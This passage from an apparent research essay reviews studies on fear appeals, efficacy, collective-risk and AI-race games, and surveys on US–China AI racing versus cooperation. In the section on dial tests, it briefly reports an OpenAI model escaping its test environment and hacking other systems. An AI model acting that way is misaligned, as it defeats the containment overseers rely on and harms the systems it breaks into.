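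Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less encouraging conclusion. They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behavior. In these, threat and efficacy each changed behavior only when the other was high. Peters and colleagues therefore advised against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

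Bigsby and Albarracín later reviewed 84 papers to find out which kind of reassurance matters (*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, 2022).

| Review | Evidence | Outcome | Effect of frightening messages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | Behavior | 0.31 with high efficacy, no clear effect with low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.29 overall |
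| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behavior | 0.35 if the message said the remedy works, 0.18 if it did not |

The first two reviews disagree partly because they measured different things. What people think is easier to change than what they do. A 2024 review of vaccination campaigns, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found 54 articles, only one of which measured behavior. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

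Tannenbaum and colleagues also recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, but not whether readers believed the remedy would work. A message without such a statement can still reach an audience with high efficacy, such as people who already know where to get a vaccine. Peters and colleagues ran a cleaner test of Witte's theory, but it covered only six experiments, too few to rule out a modest effect when efficacy is low.

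Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argued that fear changes behavior only under "specific, rare circumstances", and several groups of researchers replied. Both sides accept that telling people how to cope with the danger helps. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, a statement that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect, while a statement that people are able to carry it out added nothing. The second finding is shaky because only one of the 84 papers tested that kind of statement separately.

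In the same review, frightening messages about the environment and other social concerns had an effect of only 0.06 (11 comparisons, 2,228 participants), compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. This may matter more for AGI than the review's main result. One explanation for the difference is that a person can get tested for cancer but cannot stop climate change alone, though the review did not test this.

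### Fear and anger after September 2001

Bad news can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions affect judgment differently. In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They used news coverage of the attacks to make some participants more afraid and others angrier. In an account that appears in Schneier (2008), *Security Perception*, one of the researchers recalled choosing the video clips through pilot tests.

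*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern held among people who were already afraid or angry before the experiment. Men saw less risk than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

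Two related papers suggest why. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff) found that anger led people to name more causes for the attacks than sadness did. Baruch Fischhoff, who led a follow-up study, warned that people who let themselves become angry "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs" (Medical News Today, 2005). Anger may therefore give people a feeling of efficacy whether or not their plan is any good.

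A warning about loss of control, like one about smoke in the stratosphere, describes an impersonal hazard, though it may still make people angry at AI companies. A warning that China is about to win the race gives the audience an enemy to be angry at. If anger works there as it did in 2001, listeners will think racing is less dangerous and victory more likely, and in the two-state model both mistakes favor racing. A speaker who describes AGI as deadly and then names a rival may therefore weaken the first message.

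This is a guess about a very different situation. The participants in 2001 were thinking about terrorists who had just killed almost 3,000 people, and the researchers did not ask them about a bargain with another government. Survey experiments that mention China test the idea more directly.

### Warnings about AI

Most people who hear that AI might cause a catastrophe become more worried about it. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants' concern rose after they read any of several stories about AI harm.

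A longer warning seems able to change people's estimates of the danger substantially, at least for a few hours. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Attendees had chosen to come, and the survey had no control group. But the experts' resistance fits an earlier survey of AI specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which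 reading articles on AI safety produced only a slight and inconclusive rise in concern. Ministers' advisers are more likely to resemble the experts than the newcomers.

Critics of extinction warnings have long complained that these warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe does not reduce readers' concern about present harms, but the experiments cannot show whether a parliament with time for only one AI bill would also put present harms first.

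#### From concern to support for a policy

The closest test of Witte's model on AI is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* It divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read an article that described only the risks, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, a third read a mixture, and the fourth was a control group. Of those who read only about the risks, 9 percent rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

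All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's effect partly to readers' belief that regulation would work and partly to the article's greater credibility. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the others did.

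A strict reading of Witte's model predicts that people who read only about the risks will deny them or avoid the subject. Instead, both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people more willing to look for information and talk about AI risk. However, the survey then described an agency and a pause, which gave frightened readers two remedies to choose from. It measured what people said they would do. It also used a single article for each tone, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

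Concern about a risk also does not always make people support a policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about how an unfamiliar event would affect their own lives. They tested it on cuts to American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 and support for science funding by only 0.16. The researchers had expected a larger change on satellites because the subject divides people less. Governments and voters already have firm views about competing with China, so AGI may be more like science funding.

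#### Extinction, jobs and children

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Of the six themes covered by the 18 messages, jobs did best, children came second and extinction came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better than those about extinction, mainly among the oldest respondents and Trump voters.

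Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by rejecting the message, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory behind this explanation, using 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and none held. Extinction may instead have come last because readers found it less believable or less relevant to their lives than losing a job.

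The method also measures which message people prefer, so the least popular of the 18 messages may still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that campaign on AI risk, hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will create demand for wider regulation. It might, but a voter worried about her daughter's chatbot will probably ask for rules on chatbots, and neither she nor her representative has much reason to ask for an agreement with China about AGI.

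In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophes. The recent escape gives the audience a reason to believe in the larger danger. Focus groups are small, though, and dials record people's approval as they listen, which may not last.

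### What would give a government efficacy

Applying these findings to governments is an inference. Nearly all the experiments tested individuals, and 80 percent of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health. About half of the comparisons came from samples of 18- to 22-year-olds. No randomized experiment has tested how presidents respond to frightening briefings. But a government considering restraint, like a smoker considering quitting, has to ask whether it would work and whether it is possible.

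The first question, whether the recommended action would work, is much harder for a government. A person who quits smoking reduces her own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do. A state that stops building AGI gains little safety if its rival carries on, so response efficacy depends on whether the rival is willing to stop too and whether its stopping can be verified. Truman had no such assurance about the hydrogen bomb in 1950. In 1986, earthquake detectors provided some assurance about nuclear testing.

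For a government, self-efficacy means being able to carry out the policy at home. This requires legal power over the companies, enough officials who understand the technology, and support that lasts beyond the next election. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than for actions they must repeat. A government signs a treaty once but has to practice restraint every year, even when nothing has frightened it recently.

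In the US Senate, for example, some leaders took the threat seriously but doubted the remedy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that AI companies might "cause significant harm to the world". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He knew that many experts were asking for a pause, yet he dismissed it as unfeasible because he assumed that AI development was inevitable.

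Under Witte's model, this would count as high threat and low efficacy. But Blumenthal did not deny the danger or attack the people who warned him, and he was holding hearings on how to oversee the technology. His apparent fatalism may have been an accurate judgment that a pause could not pass the legislature, and a more frightening speech would not have changed that judgment.

A smoker who does not believe he can quit has no other good way to avoid lung cancer, so he may stop thinking about it. A government that does not believe in an agreement can still try to win the race, build defenses or threaten its rival, all of which feel like controlling the danger. General Arnold's support for force against the Soviet bomb program and the Pentagon's use of nuclear winter to justify missile defense were responses of this kind. Witte's model describes an audience that hears one recommendation and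 either follows it or retreats into denial. When a government hears several recommendations, a warning about AGI without a believable plan for restraint may help whoever has a plan for racing.

Evidence that restraint can work may therefore matter more than another description of the danger. The forum essay *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* argues from past cases that legislators can regulate a technology without mastering it. Regulation succeeded where people could see the harm and trusted the tools to prevent it, and did worse with the internet and financial derivatives. Trust seems to matter among the public too. In an American survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more, although this correlation does not prove that trust came first.

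A message that raises confidence in a remedy is useful only if the remedy deserves that confidence. A smoker who overestimates his chances of quitting loses little by trying, but a state that wrongly believes it can detect cheating may stop developing AI while its rival secretly continues, as the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Campaigners for restraint therefore need inspectors and engineers who can say truthfully what one state could detect about another's AI development, and how soon.

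## Laboratory games about a common catastrophe and about a race

Most experiments on fear record what people say they would do. Researchers have also had people play games for real money, so that holding back costs them something. In some of these games, group members must pool money to prevent a loss that would hit them all. In a 2026 experiment, two players instead raced for a prize and could go faster by taking risks.

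### Paying to prevent a loss

Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and his colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to imitate climate negotiations. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, which they knew from the start. If everyone paid €2 every round, the group would reach exactly €120.

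None of the ten groups facing a 10 percent risk reached the target, only one of ten did at 50 percent, and five of ten did at 90 percent. The failures at low risk made sense, because a player who paid a fair share kept €20, while members of a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €36 at 10 percent risk and €20 at 50 percent. At 90 percent, they would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed.

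Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, ran a similar game in Bonn in which groups failed less often, with 15 of 17 reaching the target. Groups that also faced an unrelated risk of losing everything did about as well. The players had less at stake than in 2008, only about €10 each, but a group that fell short was certain to lose 90 percent of its savings, whereas in 2008 it had a one in ten chance of losing nothing. That certainty may have made people more careful, although the Bonn players' contributions also bought real carbon permits, which could have encouraged them to give.

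Smaller groups and groups that can communicate also do better. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, recruited 351 students in Kunming, China, for a version with a 50 percent risk. A little over half of the three-person groups succeeded, but only about a tenth of the eleven-person groups did. Success rates roughly doubled when players could answer a few yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target. Some of these players were also asked whether a failed group would lose its money, and about 61 percent said yes, although everyone knew the odds were even. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little unwarranted fear may have helped.

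### A danger point nobody can locate

Milinski's players knew that €120 would be enough, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when nobody knows how much is enough. In Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the danger point required, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of their own.

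When the danger point was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one person in each gave much less than promised. When the danger point was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups bought 77 chips on average, and only one had any chance of avoiding the loss, at 7 percent. The players understood the problem, since their proposals averaged 166 chips. They then pledged about 158 per group, and 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged.

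The return on a single chip explains this. Suppose the danger point is known and the group is one chip short. A player who buys that chip for €1 saves €15. Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, and the group has already entered that range. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so the buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents. No selfish player would buy the chip, even though the ten players together would gain €2 from it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not create this problem, because the missing chip still saves its buyer €15 on average.

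By this reasoning, cooperation should break down once the range is wider than about 16 chips (€15 divided by the chip's net cost of 95 cents). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this in five conditions with 100 students each. The results for exactly 150 chips and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results and probably come from the same sessions, so only the three conditions in between seem to be new. The values in the table follow from the rules of the game.

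| Danger point | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Value to the whole group | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 (for the last chip needed) | €150.50 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0 of 10 |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. In the next condition, where the range was ten chips wider, no group avoided it.

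Uncertainty about the danger point reduced contributions less in a longer game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. When the danger point was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 percent gave as much as $120. But average contributions fell only from $119 to $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group.

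Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the danger point lay between $108 and $132, and 70 percent of these groups reached $120. Contributions in the second half clearly rose, but with ten groups in each condition, the higher success rate could be due to chance. A warning with a wider range, $84 to $156, made little difference. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is no danger point.

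### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a contest that one player could win. They recruited 471 people through the online study site Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African. Each player represented a company competing with another for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded part of the work.

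In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

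A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the condition. The loser faced no such risk. Both players could see each other's moves and progress throughout.

The next table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from these rules for a race of nine rounds (the average length), and how often people actually chose Unsafe.

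| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found no difference. One possible reason is that a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a cautious rival, and it adds only 10 percentage points of risk even in the most dangerous condition. Their second prediction, that people who chose riskier gambles beforehand would behave differently in the race, also failed.

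The researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing the first results. People played Unsafe more often in this condition, by about a third of a standard deviation, though one caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference. But the data for this condition were collected later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk, so the players may have differed in other ways too.

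The word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong for the finding, which comes from exploratory analyses of each choice after the first round. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn an even chance into 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so that players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that assumes position always has the same effect, falling behind does not increase Unsafe choices.

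There is better evidence that players responded to what their rivals did. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this may not be imitation, because two reckless players would both play Unsafe often even if neither reacted to the other. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others, the corresponding estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

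Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who copied their rival's last move. When imitation of successful players was strong, copiers who began with Unsafe did best at 60 percent risk, and copiers who began with Safe did best at 90 percent. Two copiers who both start Safe stay Safe, so in this model the first move can determine the rest of the race. The simulation matched the real players' behavior only when it included a lot of random behavior.

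### What the games suggest about messages

Governments that are told nobody can win an AGI race learn that there is a danger point, but usually not where it is. Nobody can say how capable a system must be before its developers lose control of it. Even Sagan's estimated threshold for nuclear winter spanned a fourfold range. Two governments might both accept that catastrophe lies ahead, yet each conclude that one more model is unlikely to cause it.

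Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also suggests how a warning could overcome this. Cooperation can survive a wider range of uncertainty when the loss is larger or restraint requires less sacrifice. If the loss in their game were €100 instead of €15, a selfish player would have reason to keep buying chips even with a range of 100. A government that expects AGI to kill everyone might therefore hold back without knowing the exact danger point. Their experiments did not test this, because the average loss was always €15. Strategic-prize messages have the opposite effect, because they make restraint look like a greater sacrifice.

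Governments could also agree on a limit of their own and punish anyone who crosses it. Agreeing on a cautious target would not be enough. The Magdeburg students could propose 200 chips, which would have made them safe, and 29 percent did, but nothing enforced the proposals. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

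In the climate game, contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, as some of the Kunming students did. But if a single careless developer could cause an AGI catastrophe, another country's restraint would not make up for it.

The race experiment offers only weak support for the idea that telling a government it is losing makes it reckless. The idea is more plausible given other contests, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win. Their own results suggest that news of a rival cutting corners is more provocative than news of a rival's lead. However, their players received no messages and only watched what happened. They also risked only their own winnings, so the game had no common catastrophe to warn them about.

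*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested messages in a collective-risk game. Its 1,283 participants played five rounds in small groups, with an 80 percent chance of losing a round's earnings if their group contributed too little. Groups without messages met the target in 3.75 rounds on average, and those who read a short text urging larger contributions met it in 3.76. A chatbot that argued for cooperation raised the average to between 4.2 and 4.3, mostly through its effect in the first round. A chatbot that argued for selfishness lowered it to between 2.0 and 2.5, and its effect lasted throughout the game.

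This suggests that selfish arguments persuade people more easily, but the comparison was uneven. The selfish chatbot usually asked people to cut their contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative one asked them to add one. Groups without messages already gave slightly more than they needed to, on average, so they had more room to get worse than to improve.

### Students, small sums and states

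One objection is that people playing anonymously for a few euros resemble neither governments nor diplomats who have negotiated with each other for years. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports Milinski's reply that real summits are much more complex but that the game represents the basic interaction correctly. Some of the evidence supports him. The Bonn groups played for less money than the original ones and cooperated more, so small stakes alone do not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated their experiment with volunteers from 33 nations.

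Researchers have made some of the games more like diplomacy. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played three games in succession. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) analyzed games that people in Spain played once a day for 28 days. One of these experiments suggested that groups gradually settle on norms about how much to give, and then react less to changes in the risk. Long diplomacy may therefore make restraint more stable than short games suggest.

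Repetition helps partly because people learn from failure. Anna Dreber, then a researcher at Harvard, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed Milinski's game might do better if they played again. Governments could learn this way from smaller AI accidents, but not from one that killed everyone.

The games also leave out much of what governments do. The players had no voters, companies or advisers to satisfy, and none could develop anything in secret. In the AI race, players saw every move their rivals made, which is better verification than any arms treaty has provided, and still chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. But they could not talk, sign an agreement or punish a rival for breaking one. The experiment therefore shows that people may race even when they can see what the other side is doing, but not how they would behave if they could also make a deal.

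## Survey experiments and polls on competing with China or cooperating

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested arguments for and against racing, which the players in the AI race game never read. In June 2018 they gave 2,000 American adults different short texts about an AI arms race with China and asked what the United States should do. The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, and its texts were about military AI, not AGI. It is still the closest test of how the two messages affect the public, because it compared them in one survey and asked about both racing and cooperation.

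### Three articles about an arms race

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The control group read nothing more, while everyone else also read one of three articles.

The first article argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The second warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three". The third repeated this warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking,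 who said AI might be the worst event in the history of civilization but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Participants then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

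| Article | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war, quoting Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Risk of war, quoting Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the Musk article had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. This effect is about as small as that of Ingram's nuclear-winter graphics on support for a nuclear strike.

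The 27 percent seems to be the relative fall in the average answer, on a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Among people who gave an opinion, the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43. Assigning the overall average to those who answered "don't know" makes the fall almost exactly 27 percent. But this percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or about 5 percent. They describe the effect better in their own summary, where they write that the article "slightly decreases" support.

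None of the articles significantly changed support for cooperation. The article about staying ahead did not raise support for military investment either, and the small differences in the table are in the opposite direction. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could only test whether reading more about a race changed people's responses. It therefore does not show that race talk is harmless.

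### Musk, Hawking or chance

The Musk and Hawking articles contained the same warning, so any real difference in their effects must come from the quotations. One possible explanation is that readers found worry about a technology race more striking from Musk, who ran technology companies. Hawking was one of the world's most famous scientists, but he had died that March.

The two men also said different things. Musk blamed competition between countries for a future war, which is an argument against joining an arms race. Hawking talked about AI in general and ended hopefully, so his readers could reasonably conclude that the United States should manage AI well and keep investing in it. To separate the speaker's effect from that of the words, researchers would have to print each quotation under both names.

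There may also be no difference to explain. A simple test on the raw counts gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the Musk article against the control group, which is narrowly significant after correcting for the experiment's six comparisons. But the same test shows no clear difference between the Musk and Hawking groups (p is about 0.14), although the gap is wider after weighting the answers to match the American population.

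Another experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, randomly varied who delivered real statements about security threats from China that the Biden and Trump administrations had described in similar terms. The statements increased support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the messenger came from. Americans may therefore not need to hear a warning about China from their own party to be swayed by it. The result is weaker evidence about warnings that AI itself is dangerous, because the public has heard far less from its leaders on that subject.

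### Wanting both

Many participants in the 2018 experiment wanted both to invest in military AI and to cooperate with China. Support for one policy barely predicted support for the other (the correlation was −0.05). According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who had read the Musk article, so they were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives.

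Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation wanted more military investment. This figure does not fit the near-zero correlation between the two answers, because supporters of cooperation should then have backed military investment about as often as everyone else, nearly half the time. The 29 percent is probably the share of all participants who wanted both.

Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who want to communicate the dangers of an arms race have to explain that American investment in military AI makes Chinese cooperation less likely. They suggest testing opinion articles or videos that explain this. Their advice is sensible, but it assumes that the participants had overlooked the trade-off. Some may have thought the United States would get a better agreement by negotiating from strength. Governments often think so too, as Truman's and Reagan's did about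 nuclear weapons.

### When a rival already has the weapon

Messages about competition have a clearer effect when they concern a particular weapon. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human operator. The political scientist Michael Horowitz described an experiment in which public support for these weapons rose when the text presented them as more necessary (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016).

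Gallup found something similar in a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when people were asked to suppose that another country was developing them.

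*AI on the Battlefield?* tested this with random assignment in a study of 2,500 Americans. People who learned that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of developing them, but their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield did not change.

News that allies, as well as rivals, were developing the weapons raised support, although few Americans expect an ally to attack. Part of the effect may therefore come from a feeling that the weapons are becoming normal or can't be stopped. If so, a campaigner who warns that everyone is racing to build AGI may make racing seem more acceptable, even without mentioning an enemy.

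In both this study and Zhang and Dafoe's, messages changed people's views on building military AI but not on cooperating. One reason may be that survey participants give up nothing by endorsing cooperation, so most people who might support it already say they do.

Two small experiments, on 39 and 40 Americans, fit this explanation. The first asked people a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The second asked participants to imagine being president and decide whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes toward cooperation, which were already favorable. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave ratings of 5.6 to 6.1 to the idea that a joint international project would be better than a race. In the second experiment, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized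 the attack, but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly.

With about 20 people in each group, however, an experiment will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, three times the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages. A pilot study with 42 members of an online group used the same crisis and did find a difference. Those who had read about it put the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China, such as mutual inspections of AI laboratories, 5 to 9 percentage points higher. The combined result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and it concerns what people expected to happen, not what they wanted. All three studies are too small to provide strong evidence.

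### The same messages in China

Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese respondents too, but nobody seems to have repeated their experiment in China. The nearest substitute is a 2025 experiment by Lee, Larsen and Wu, *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. Reminding Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share their personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism probably explains it.

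Sharing data is a small sacrifice, and the researchers did not ask about an agreement with Washington. But companies need data to build AI, so the reminders may have made people more willing to help their country compete. When American officials tell voters that the United States must win, some Chinese citizens will hear it too and may react the same way.

Warnings about a specific malfunction may work about equally well in the United States and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which researchers told some people about the risk that autonomous weapons would hit the wrong targets. People in all four countries responded similarly to this information. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents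 were more supportive of the weapons overall, so an equally effective warning may still leave a larger share of people in favor there.

Chinese respondents are also more optimistic about AI in general. Lawfare reports that in a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Elite Chinese students disagree about whether safe AI requires cooperation with the United States. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, reports that about a quarter of those surveyed thought it did not.

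### Safety rules and international rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 about what kind of AI regulation they wanted. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's popularity. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and were either national or international.

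Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large and came from five of the countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most for AGI, were the only countries surveyed whose citizens did not favor international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the leading AI powers have more to lose from shared rules, as researchers have found in trade and environmental policy. The Chinese preference for safety was also weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.072), while the American preference was among the strongest.

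Chinese citizens may still support an agreement with the United States. The survey asked about regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war, and someone who wants Beijing to regulate factory software could also welcome a treaty on AGI. Across the seven countries combined, respondents more strongly preferred international rules for warfare, where one country's decisions affect others most directly.

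People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Support for international rules was stronger among people who already believed in solving global problems together, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. These are correlations, but they fit the experiments. Frightening messages about AI may make people want stricter rules without making them want to share those rules with a rival.

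### Why the polls seem to disagree

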